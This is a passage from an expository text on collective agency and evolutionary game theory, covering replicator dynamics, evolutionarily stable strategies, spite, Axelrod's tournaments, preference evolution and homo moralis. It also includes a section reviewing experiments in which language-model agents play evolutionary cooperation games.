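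Jørgensen and colleagues make this precise with two causal models. The detailed model contains every member of the group and describes how each responds to circumstances and to the others. The simpler model replaces the members with a single agent that maximises a utility function. A translation matches events in the detailed model to events in the simpler one. The simpler model is faithful if changing the detailed model and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the change and making it in the simpler model. This must hold for every change the translation covers, and the two models must also agree when nothing is changed. This is more demanding than fitting a utility function to what the group has already done, because the model must also correctly predict what the group would do in other circumstances.

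Their main example is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning. The program has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and tries only to make those predictions accurate. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at the reward itself.

Suppose the actor can choose action 0 or action 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.7. Otherwise the program ends up in state 0. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If we swap the two states' chances of a reward, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor chooses action 0. In both cases the program does what a single agent that wanted the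 reward would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is true for all values of these probabilities.

This solves a puzzle about the program's incentives. An existing method for finding incentives in causal diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state, although the program as a whole clearly steers towards high-reward states. Earlier researchers had suggested treating the program as one agent but gave no argument for doing so. The proof assumes the critic's predictions are perfect. While a real critic is still learning, the actor may choose an action that brings less reward, and the single-agent model will then be wrong.

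Sharing a goal isn't enough to make two agents into one. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with Hi-Lo, where two agents who only make best replies to each other may both choose Low. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose High, so a single-agent model of the pair isn't faithful. It becomes faithful if each agent chooses as though the other will respond to its choice, as in strong Stackelberg reasoning.

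### Trivial agents

Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as an agent if we can choose its utility function freely. Suppose a stone has a utility of 5 whatever happens. Lying still then maximises its utility, but so would anything else it did. Calling the stone an agent can't lead to a false prediction, because the description is consistent with any behaviour. Hodgson's complaint about utility maximisation applies fully here.

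To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two situations. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, members whose behaviour never responds to anything can't form a non-trivial agent. But a weathervane still counts as a non-trivial agent, because it behaves differently when the wind changes and, with a constant utility function, its behaviour is always optimal. Ruling it out would require a utility function that excludes some of the things the weathervane might have done.

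### Comparing voting rules

Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a group resembles a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, up to a point, but are harmed by the world's total pollution. The researchers changed how much citizens wanted to pollute, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting pollution levels.

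They then tried to predict these levels with a model of only five agents, one per country. They gave each country a utility function of the same form as a citizen's and trained a neural network to predict how changes among the citizens would alter that function. They trained the network on 1,000 examples, tested it on another 500, and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the change.

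| Voting rule | Model's error | Baseline's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total utility** | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| **Median vote** | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| **Random dictator** | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the highest-total-utility rule, each country chooses the level that gives its citizens the most utility in total, and payments remove their incentive to lie about what they want. Economists call this combination the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Under the median rule, each country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, each country picks one citizen by lottery to decide.

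It makes sense to speak of what a country wants under the first two rules, but much less sense under a lottery, because a country ruled by a randomly chosen dictator may want something quite different after the next draw, even though each dictator is consistent.

The percentages aren't a pure measure of agency, though, because they also reflect the neural network's errors. Under the first rule, the countries are single agents by this test, since adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form that the model assumes. The remaining error comes from the network. The experiment also avoids Condorcet's problem, because each citizen has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Black showed that voters like this don't produce cycles. It would be interesting to compare the median rule's score with that of majority voting among citizens with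 preferences like Gita's.

A country with a permanent dictator would also pass the test perfectly, because its choices would be one citizen's choices. Arrow ruled out dictatorship because he wanted the group's ranking to reflect its members' preferences, but the behavioural test has no such requirement.

### What the behavioural test leaves out

Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that their definition captures everything philosophers mean by agency. List and Pettit require a group agent to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. It must also keep its judgments consistent, which matters when other people rely on what it says. A court that voted only on verdicts might be easy to predict, and so pass the behavioural test, even if its published reasons contradicted its verdicts. List and Pettit also hold that a group agent can bear responsibility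 for what it does if it can make judgments about what it ought to do, an ability that predictability alone doesn't guarantee.

The harvesting game shows how much the two accounts can differ, though neither Jørgensen and colleagues nor List and Pettit discuss it. Suppose the value of a unit is c minus the total harvest, where c has so far been 12 but can now change. Two selfish harvesters take c/3 each, or 2c/3 together. A single agent maximising their total earnings would take c/2, so modelling the pair as such an agent fails. When c is 12, for example, the model predicts a harvest of 6, but the harvesters take 8.

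A single agent that chose the total harvest h to maximise h(c − 0.75h) would raise h until c − 1.5h = 0. It would therefore take 2c/3, the same total as the two harvesters. If a tax reduced c from 12 to 9, both the agent and the pair would cut their harvest from 8 to 6. The pair passes the behavioural test as long as only c changes.

The pair therefore counts as a collective agent, although each harvester cares only about its own catch, not about maximising h(c − 0.75h). List and Pettit wouldn't count them as a group agent, because they have no common judgments, no record to live up to and no procedure for making joint decisions. A regulator could still use the single-agent model to predict the effect of a tax, but would have to negotiate with each harvester to get them to promise a smaller catch.

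## How evolution can produce rational outcomes without reasoning

Two harvesters can end up taking 4 each without either working out a best reply. They might copy whoever earned the most last season, or keep to an inherited habit and go out of business if it pays badly. Several theorists have argued that selection of this kind can replace calculation. If they are right, we can predict behaviour by assuming agents are rational, even when the agents aren't thinking at all.

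Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, trace natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants survive and reproduce better than others. Imitation can meet the same conditions. Suppose hunters try different techniques, novices copy them fairly accurately, and the hunters who bring home the most meat attract the most novices. The techniques that spread may look like the result of careful cost–benefit analysis, even though nobody did that analysis.

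### The replicator equation

The standard mathematical model of this process describes a population in which each agent always uses the same strategy. For any strategy i,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

- **dxᵢ/dt** is the rate at which strategy i's share of the population changes.
- **xᵢ** is its current share. If nobody uses a strategy, its share stays at zero, because nobody can inherit or copy it.
- **fᵢ** is the average payoff of the agents who use it. This usually depends on how common every other strategy is.
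- **f̄** is the average payoff in the whole population, x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … .

A strategy therefore becomes more common when its payoff is above average and less common when it is below. The encyclopedia article *Evolutionary game theory* lists the equation's assumptions, including an infinite population, random mixing and offspring that use exactly their parent's strategy. Payoffs here stand for numbers of offspring or imitators. Unlike utilities, they must be comparable between agents.

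The Stag Hunt shows what the equation can and can't achieve. In a version with simpler payoffs than before, hunting stag pays 4 if one's partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 3. If a share x of the population hunts stag and partners meet at random, stag hunters earn 4x on average and hare hunters earn 3. The equation then simplifies to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

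Stag hunting spreads only if x, the share of the population that hunts stag, is above 3/4. At x = 0.8 the share grows at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, and at x = 0.7 it shrinks at a rate of 0.042. If every starting share is equally likely, three in four populations end up hunting only hare. Each member then gets 3, rather than the 4 each would get if everyone hunted stag.

Individual best-reply reasoning would lead to the same outcome as selection here. A hunter who knew that 70 per cent of the others hunted stag would expect 2.8 from joining them and would rationally choose hare. Both have the same difficulty reaching the better equilibrium.

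### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists often want to know which behaviour can last once it is common, without modelling every step by which it became common. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) define it as one where, if the whole population adopts it, no mutant strategy can do better.

Let u(s, m) be the payoff from using s against a partner who uses m. In a large population whose members meet in random pairs, s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m, one of these conditions holds:

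1. u(s, s) is greater than u(m, s).
2. u(s, s) equals u(m, s), and u(s, m) is greater than u(m, m).

Nearly all of a rare mutant's partners use the common strategy s, so whether the mutant spreads depends mainly on how its payoff against s compares with the payoff s earns against itself. If those payoffs are equal, the outcome depends on how each strategy does in the rare meetings with mutants.

An evolutionarily stable strategy always forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, since otherwise some mutant would do better against it. A strategy that forms a strict Nash equilibrium with itself, meaning that anyone who changed alone would be worse off, is always evolutionarily stable. Hunting stag and hunting hare are both evolutionarily stable in the stag hunt for this reason.

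The converse can fail when the equilibrium is not strict. Hunting stag with a probability of 3/4 is also a Nash equilibrium, because against such a partner both stag and hare yield an expected payoff of 3. But a mutant who always hunts stag spreads, because it gets 4 when it meets another like itself, while an agent using the mixed strategy gets only 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75 against that mutant.

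The replicator equation also leads to a Nash equilibrium if every strategy is present at the start and the strategies' shares of the population settle down. However, the shares may never settle. In rock–paper–scissors, paper spreads when rock is common, scissors then spreads at paper's expense, and the shares can keep cycling forever.

Selection can also remove dominated strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 1 + 4x. Defectors always earn 1 + x more, and the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows at this rate. Even if 99 per cent cooperate at first, cooperation eventually dies out, and the average payoff falls from almost 3 to 1.

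Under the replicator equation, a strategy dies out if it is strictly dominated, meaning that another strategy does better in every situation, and if every strategy was present at the start. A strategy that does worse in some situations and equally well in the rest may survive. For example, refusing an insulting offer in the ultimatum game costs money only when someone makes such an offer. If low offers disappear first, people who would refuse them earn as much as everyone else. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed in 2011 that even strictly dominated strategies can survive if agents change strategy according to many plausible rules other than the replicator equation.

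### When success means beating a neighbour

The two conditions above assume that a mutant is too rare to affect everyone else's average payoff. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) drops this assumption. In a small population, a mutant can spread by reducing other agents' payoffs, even if this also lowers its own. Schaffer calls this behaviour "spiteful" and shows that it becomes stronger as the population gets smaller.

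The harvesting game with a population of two is an extreme case (the numbers that follow are calculated here, not taken from Schaffer). Suppose the harvester that earned less each season copies the other, and occasionally one of them tries a different amount. If they take x and y, the first harvester's lead is

x(12 − x − y) − y(12 − x − y) = (x − y)(12 − x − y).

As long as the total harvest is below 12, whoever takes more earns more.

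| Both have been taking | One tries | It earns | Its partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| **4** | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| **5** | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| **6** | 7 | −7 | −6 |
| **6** | 3 | 9 | 18 |

A harvester that raises its harvest from 4 to 5 earns 15 instead of 16, but its partner's earnings fall from 16 to 12. The partner now earns less, so it copies the larger harvest, and both then earn 10. A harvester's lead over its partner is largest when it harvests 6, whatever the partner harvests, so the only stable outcome is 6 each. Each unit is then worth nothing and both earn 0, compared with 16 each if both had maximised their own earnings.

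The last row of the table shows why they stay at 6. A harvester that cuts back from 6 to 3 raises its earnings from 0 to 9, but its partner earns 18, so it copies its partner and returns to 6. If it had compared its earnings with what it earned last season, it would have kept the smaller harvest.

In a large population with random pairing, the stable harvest is 4. A harvester that takes more than 4 still hurts its partner, but that partner is only one of many agents with whom others compare it. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, works out the general condition for a population of N agents divided into separate groups. For harvesters in pairs, suppose everyone takes s and one of them takes slightly more. For each extra unit, its earnings change by 12 − 3s and its partner's fall by s, so the average earnings of the other N − 1 harvesters fall by s/(N − 1). The harvest is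 stable when

12 − 3s + s/(N − 1) = 0.

| Population | Stable harvest | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 6 | 0 |
| **4** | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| **10** | 4.15 | 15.3 |
| **100** | 4.01 | 15.9 |
| **Very large** | 4 | 16 |

Only in the limit does selection reproduce the Nash equilibrium of agents who maximise their own earnings.

Ireland also asks whether anyone would copy a mutant that has gone bankrupt. Suppose each harvester in a population of two must pay a fixed cost of 10 per season, and nobody copies a harvester that makes a loss. The stable harvest is then 5 each. Each harvester earns 5 × 2 = 10 before the fixed cost, so it breaks even. A harvester that took more would make a loss, while one that took less would earn less than its partner. Spite therefore drives profits down to zero but no further. The harvesters are worse off, but their customers get a larger catch at a lower price.

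### Do firms behave as if they maximised profit?

In the mid-twentieth century, economists used selection to answer critics who said that managers don't calculate the way economic theory assumes. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted that managers lack the information to maximise profit. He proposed treating the economy as a mechanism that selects among the actions firms try according to their results. A lucky firm can then survive as easily as a clever one, and economists can analyse the survivors without assuming that any firm maximised profit.

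Milton Friedman used a similar idea in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that a firm that behaves very differently from a profit maximiser will lose money and eventually disappear. Economists can therefore assume that surviving firms behave as if they had solved the maximisation problem.

Some economic regularities need even less than this. Bhui and colleagues point out that a budget can make buyers obey the law of demand on average, whatever their reasons for buying. Suppose shoppers each have 10 to spend and choose at random how much to spend on rice. If a bag costs 1, they buy 5 bags on average, and if it costs 2, they buy 2.5.

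The economist Sidney Winter, who examined Friedman's argument in detail from the 1960s, asked what the market selects. If a firm makes a large profit this year but changes its methods next year, the methods that earned the profit don't persist. Selection works only if firms have lasting habits and the profitable firms grow. Winter and Richard Nelson later built a theory of economic change on such habits, which they called routines. They also recognised that as some firms grow and others shrink, the conditions for profitability change too.

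In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley model an economy in which prices change as firms grow, because growing firms buy more inputs and sell more output. If firms can grow only by reinvesting their own profits, selection favours those that maximise profit, although the economy as a whole need not become efficient. If firms can also attract outside investors, selection may not even favour profit maximisers.

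Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* adds the problem of spite. A firm large enough to affect its rivals can give up some profit and harm them more than itself, as the harvester did by moving from 4 to 5. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals. Friedman's argument is therefore most convincing for markets with many small firms, stable conditions and growth paid for out of profits.

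The effect of irrational agents on a market also depends on how others respond to them. Bhui and colleagues distinguish between situations where agents gain by doing the opposite of others and situations where they gain by matching them. If one harvester mistakenly takes 5 instead of 4, a rational partner who expects this takes 3.5, which cancels half of the error. But a rational stag hunter who expects a partner to hunt hare by mistake will hunt hare too, which doubles the error. Financial bubbles can grow in the same way, when rational traders buy overpriced shares because they expect others to keep buying.

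In *Inverse Generative Social Science*, the modeller Joshua Epstein (2023) objects to the words "as if", asking whether falling rocks behave as if they were solving Newton's equations. Agents could also reach an optimum by imitation or by wandering at random, so we could equally say that they behave as if they were imitating. The difference matters even if, like Friedman, we only want accurate predictions, because habit and calculation lead to different predictions when conditions change. Suppose the value of a unit in the harvesting game falls from 12 − x − y to 9 − x − y. Harvesters who calculate cut their harvests from 4 to 3 at once and earn 9 each, while those with a habit of taking 4 earn only 4 each until a better habit spreads.

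### Axelrod's tournaments and what came after

Selection removes cooperators in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can survive when the game is repeated. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the game against each other many times. Tit for tat, one of the simplest, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament, which tit for tat also won.

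The replicator equation helps explain this success. Suppose a population contains only tit for tat and permanent defectors, and matches last L rounds on average. Two agents using tit for tat earn 3L each. An agent using tit for tat earns L − 1 against a defector, who earns L + 4. Two defectors earn L each. If L is greater than 2, tit for tat spreads once its share of the population exceeds 1/(2L − 3).

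| Chance that each round is the last | Average number of rounds | Share that tit for tat needs |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 10 | 6% |
| **25%** | 4 | 20% |
| **75%** | 1.33 | It can't spread |

Repetition turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, and long matches lower the threshold for cooperation.

Tit for tat never scores more than its partner in a match. It did well in Axelrod's tournaments because strategies were ranked by their total score against all opponents. In a population of two, a player that always defects would beat it by 14 to 9 over ten rounds, and tit for tat would disappear if players copied the higher scorer.

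Later research found other weaknesses in tit for tat. An agent that always cooperates does equally well among agents using tit for tat, so unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance until defectors can invade. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no deterministic rule is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game if matches are long enough and players never make mistakes.

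If one of two agents using tit for tat defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average a payoff of 2.5 per round instead of 3. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in the early 1990s that a more generous version, which sometimes forgives a defection, does better when mistakes happen.

They also studied a rule called win–stay, lose–shift, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1. If one of two agents using this rule defects by accident, it earns 5 and repeats its move, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1 and return to cooperating. But against a permanent defector, an agent using this rule alternates between cooperating and defecting, and averages only 0.5 per round. Which rule lasts depends on how often agents make mistakes, how long matches are and which other rules are present.

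### Evolutionary tournaments with language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into similar tournaments. In the main experiments, ten classic rules, one Gemini model and one OpenAI model each started with two agents. Over five phases, all 24 agents played each other, and the rules and models that scored best gained agents at the expense of the rest. The models were told the payoffs and the chance that the match would end after each round, and they gave a written explanation for every move.

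When that chance was 75 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 2 per cent of the time and grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 per cent of the time and died out. The remaining 8 agents used a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. This fits the table above, in which cooperation fails in matches that short. At 10 per cent, GPT-4o mini's cooperation did better, and it grew from 2 agents to 3, while Gemini stayed at 2.

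When the chance was 25 per cent, the number of agents of each type didn't change in the tournament with these two models. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign of a balanced population, but their method makes change unlikely. They multiply each type's number of agents by the square of the ratio of its score to the average score, then round to the nearest whole number. A type with two agents must score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third, or 13 per cent below to lose one. They also ran each tournament only once.

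Other researchers ask models to write complete strategies, which a computer then plays. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis et al., 2025) introduced this method, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied it to four newer models.

Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of twelve agents. At each step, a copy of one agent replaced another agent, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one attitude remained.

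When the types of agent started in equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the range rose to between 14 and 40 per cent, so cooperation lost most of its advantage.

Chance matters a lot in such a small population. In one case, GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies from the basic prompt, and the population started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. The published payoffs imply that cooperative agents earn about 1.6 per round in this mix and aggressive ones about 1.0, but aggressive agents took over in 22 per cent of runs. The replicator equation leaves out these chance effects because it assumes an infinite population.

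### Cultural evolution among language models

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), models revised each other's strategies over ten generations. In each generation, twelve agents repeatedly met new partners and chose how much of their resources to give away. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up, and donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

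Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while those based on GPT-4o became less generous. But in Claude's five runs, cooperation failed in the two where the first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent, and grew in the three where it gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that initial generosity must pass a threshold for cooperation to grow, as in a stag hunt, though five runs are too few to establish this.

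This process involves reasoning as well as selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models' revisions may therefore explain some of the change that appears to come from selection. Vallinder and Hughes note that separating the two effects would require testing new strategies against a fixed population.

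Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulate 512 people who each choose a language model and tell it to be either selfish or concerned for the group. The models write strategies for three games, and people tend to copy the choices of others who earn more. In the public goods game, everyone shares the doubled contributions equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, a shared stock recovers fully if everyone harvests with restraint, but is permanently depleted if everyone harvests intensively in the first round.

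| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% |
| **Common pool** | 91% | 15% |

The percentages run from the worst possible total payoff to the best. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games.

Willis and colleagues think that small groups help because some of them happen to contain only cooperators, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the population is cooperative, a cooperator's partners are all cooperative one time in eight in a group of four, but almost never in a group of 64. Contributors also get back less of each unit they contribute as groups grow, from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the decline in cooperation comes from group size alone.

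These results are compatible with Zúñiga Bolívar's because an agent in a two-player game can punish a partner who defects, while an agent in a large anonymous group can respond to defection only by ceasing to cooperate with everyone.

Multiplying all payoffs by the same number can change how imitators behave, even when it wouldn't change what a rational player does. Under one common rule of imitation, the probability that a person copies someone who earned d more than they did is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A lead of 0.2 gives a probability of 55 per cent. If all payoffs were ten times as large, the lead would be 2 and the probability 88 per cent. Willis and colleagues use this rule but first convert everyone's earnings to a scale from 0 to 1, which removes the effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that larger payoffs helped permanent defectors in an evolutionary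 model with a finite population, whereas five language models, taken together, became more cooperative when payoffs were larger. The comparison is only descriptive, because the language models weren't evolving.

### Evolving rules to fit a social pattern

In all these simulations, researchers start with agents and see what society results. Epstein proposes working backwards as well, an approach he calls inverse generative social science. A researcher chooses a social pattern to explain, such as a distribution of wealth, and supplies simple building blocks for the agents' rules and ways to combine them. A computer assembles many candidate rules, runs a simulated society with each, and scores how closely the result matches the pattern. It then combines and alters the best rules and repeats the process.

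Joshua Epstein's motto for agent-based modelling is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it". He stresses that growing a pattern is not enough to explain it, because a ridiculous rule can also produce the right pattern. He particularly wants to use the method to find alternatives to the rational agent, with rules that combine emotion, limited deliberation and social influence.

The harvesting game shows how many rules can fit the same pattern. Suppose the target is for two harvesters to settle at 4 each. Let c be the value of a unit when nobody harvests, here 12, and let y be the partner's last harvest. A computer might find three rules that work:

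- Take (c − y)/2.
- Take c/3.
- Always take 4.

If c falls to 9, the first two rules lead to harvests of 3, while the last still gives 4. If c stays at 12 and the partner always takes 6, the best-reply rule (c − y)/2 gives 3 and c/3 gives 4. Epstein welcomes several candidates because researchers can then look for evidence to decide between them.

Unlike a market, this method selects rules for how well they reproduce the researcher's data, whether or not they benefit the agents that follow them. If the target pattern is a financial panic, the successful rules may ruin every agent in the simulation. The fact that a rule evolved this way is therefore not evidence that it is rational.

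### When "evolved" supports "rational"

Suppose we find a population of harvesters who all take 4, and nobody can say why. To infer that each behaves as if it were maximising its earnings, we need to know that some harvesters have tried other amounts, that successful habits spread fairly accurately, and that conditions have stayed the same for long enough. We also need to know that harvesters spread by earning more, not by reducing the earnings of the few others they compete with. If these conditions hold, selection gives us good reason to expect each harvester's behaviour to be close to a best reply.

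Selection gives much less reason to expect a good outcome for the group than to expect best replies from individuals. Hare hunters in the Stag Hunt and the defectors who remain in the Prisoner's Dilemma are all making best replies, yet each group would do better if everyone cooperated. Selection also doesn't show that anyone reasoned well. Bhui and colleagues distinguish behaviour that fails a standard of reason from behaviour to which the standard doesn't apply, and an inherited habit may be the second kind.

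Evolution can help with the regress that arises when an agent has to decide how long to think, since that decision also takes thought. Bhui and colleagues suggest that slower processes such as evolution and culture can supply the fixed starting points that faster ones need. A habit of taking the first adequate nest could spread because animals that searched longer left fewer offspring, without any animal working out the drawbacks of searching.

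Selection may also favour behaviour that does not serve an agent's own goals. Suppose a shopkeeper closes every August because she values the holiday more than the profit she gives up. If competitors who stay open reinvest their extra profits and drive her out of business, the surviving shops will behave as if they maximised profit. But closing in August was rational for her, given what she wanted.

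## Which preferences evolution favours

The shopkeeper who closed every August reasoned well but lost her shop because of her preferences. If shopkeepers pass their preferences on to their successors, preferences like hers will gradually become rarer. Selection can therefore act on preferences, while agents work out for themselves how to satisfy them.

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari modelled this process in 1992, in what is now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. It repeats four steps:

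1. Each agent has a utility function that it inherited or copied.
2. Agents meet in pairs, and each makes the choice that best serves its own utility function, given what it expects its partner to do.
3. The two choices determine each agent's material success, such as its catch, its income or its number of offspring.
4. Utility functions whose owners have above-average success become more common.

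Evolution may not favour selfish agents when agents can see what others want. An agent that wants something other than material success can then achieve at least as much material success as a selfish agent.

### When agents can see each other's preferences

Suppose everyone in a large population of harvesters is selfish, so each takes 4 and earns 16. A newcomer is spiteful and gives its partner's earnings a weight of −1/3. If the partner knows this, in equilibrium the newcomer takes 4.8 and earns 17.28, while the partner takes 3.6 and earns 12.96. The newcomer earns more than the 16 that selfish harvesters earn with each other because its partner expects a large harvest and cuts back.

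Spite can therefore spread, and once everyone has a weight of −1/3, no other weight does better. A harvester with this weight takes 6 − x/3 when it expects its partner to take x, so the partner earns x(6 − 2x/3), which is highest at x = 4.5. Two harvesters with a weight of −1/3 each take this amount when they meet, and each earns 13.5.

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, a survey of this research, analyses a similar fishing game in which each person's fishing harms the other less. A spiteful newcomer then earns only slightly more than the selfish residents, 16.02 compared with 16. Selection instead favours some altruism in teamwork, where one person's effort makes the other's more productive. If you can see that I care about you, you expect more effort from me and so work harder yourself. Alger speculates that families may have become more generous where people hunted whales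 together than in farming societies.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) allowed agents to have any preferences over the outcomes of a game, not just different weights on a partner's earnings. They found that only efficient outcomes can survive when agents can see each other's preferences perfectly, according to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023).

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose everyone defects, and a few newcomers are indifferent between all outcomes. Any choice is a best reply for them, so they can defect against the residents and cooperate with each other. They earn 1 against residents, as the residents do, but 3 when they meet each other, so mutual defection can't last. The spiteful harvesters escape this kind of invasion only because preferences in that model can differ in just one way, the weight placed on the partner's earnings.

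### When preferences are hidden

If partners can't see the spiteful newcomer's preferences, they keep taking 4. The newcomer then takes (12 − (2/3) × 4)/2 = 4.67 and earns 15.56, less than the 16 that selfish harvesters earn. Dekel and colleagues found that when agents meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, selection favours self-interested behaviour.

They also found that a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can upset an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the indifferent newcomers could cooperate when they recognised each other and defect otherwise, so even rare recognition would give them an advantage. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this depends on how informative the signal of a partner's preferences is. If the signal reveals almost nothing, every strict equilibrium remains stable, however often agents receive it. A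 newcomer who cooperated whenever it saw such a signal would mostly be cooperating with defectors.

### Assortment and homo moralis

Even when agents can't see each other's preferences, evolution doesn't always favour selfishness, because agents may not meet at random. Relatives, neighbours and former schoolmates interact more often than strangers, and they are more likely to share preferences. This tendency for similar agents to meet is called assortment. We can measure it by r, the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another member of the same type. If agents in a large population meet at random, r is 0.

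Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that with assortment and hidden preferences, selection favours agents with the utility function

(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the material payoff from choosing x when one's partner chooses y, so the first part is ordinary self-interest. In the second part, π(x, x) is the payoff the agent would get if its partner also chose x, whatever the partner does. Alger and Weibull call such an agent *homo moralis* and call κ its degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish. At κ = 1 it makes the choice that would be best for it if its partner chose the same, much like Roemer's Kantian optimiser.

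Their main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the assortment, κ = r. To see why, suppose everyone takes s except for a rare type that takes m. A member of the rare type meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone who takes s, so on average it earns

(1 − r)·π(m, s) + r·π(m, m).

This is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ = r. If the residents choose the harvest that maximises it, a rare type that harvests a different amount can't do better.

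In the harvesting game, the utility function is (1 − κ)x(12 − x − y) + κx(12 − 2x). It is highest when

(1 − κ)(12 − 2x − y) + κ(12 − 4x) = 0.

In equilibrium x = y, so 12 − (3 + κ)x = 0 and each harvester takes 12/(3 + κ). The table uses Alger and Weibull's values of r for siblings and half-siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents.

| Who meets whom | r = κ | Harvest each | Earnings each |
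|---|---|---|---|
| **Strangers at random** | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| **Half-siblings** | 1/4 | 3.69 | 17.04 |
| **Full siblings** | 1/2 | 3.43 | 17.63 |
| **Only one's own type** | 1 | 3 | 18 |

Suppose r is 1/2 and the residents are selfish. A rare type that takes 3 earns 15 when it meets a resident and 18 when it meets its own type, an average of 16.5. The residents earn about 16, so the rare type spreads. If the residents take 3.43 instead, a rare type that takes 3 averages 17.36 and one that takes 4 averages 17.14, both less than the residents' 17.63.

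### Morality and altruism

Harvesters who give their partner's earnings a weight of *a* each take 12/(3 + *a*), which equals the harvest of 12/(3 + κ) when *a* = κ. But the two motives lead to different behaviour when a partner does something unexpected. A harvester with κ = 1 takes 3 whatever its partner does, while one with *a* = 1 takes 6 minus its partner's harvest. A fully altruistic harvester paired with a selfish one therefore takes nothing, while its partner takes 6 and earns 36.

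*Homo moralis* can also solve the Hi-Lo problem, which altruism could not. If a player expects her partner to choose Low, choosing Low gives her a utility of 1, while choosing High gives (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 2 = 2κ. If κ is above 1/2, she still chooses High, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose High. Like Duijf's, this utility function rewards a player for the choice itself as well as for the result.

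Morality in this sense isn't always kinder than selfishness. Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, in which a visitor arrives in a country where everyone always chooses A in a two-player game. If both players choose A, they get 0.5 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. If both choose B, they get nothing.

A selfish visitor chooses B, which gives her 1 and her host 2. A visitor with κ = 1 does what would be best if both players behaved alike, which is to choose A with probability 0.6. On average she gets 0.7 and her host gets 1.1, so both are worse off than if she had been selfish.

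### The Prisoner's Dilemma

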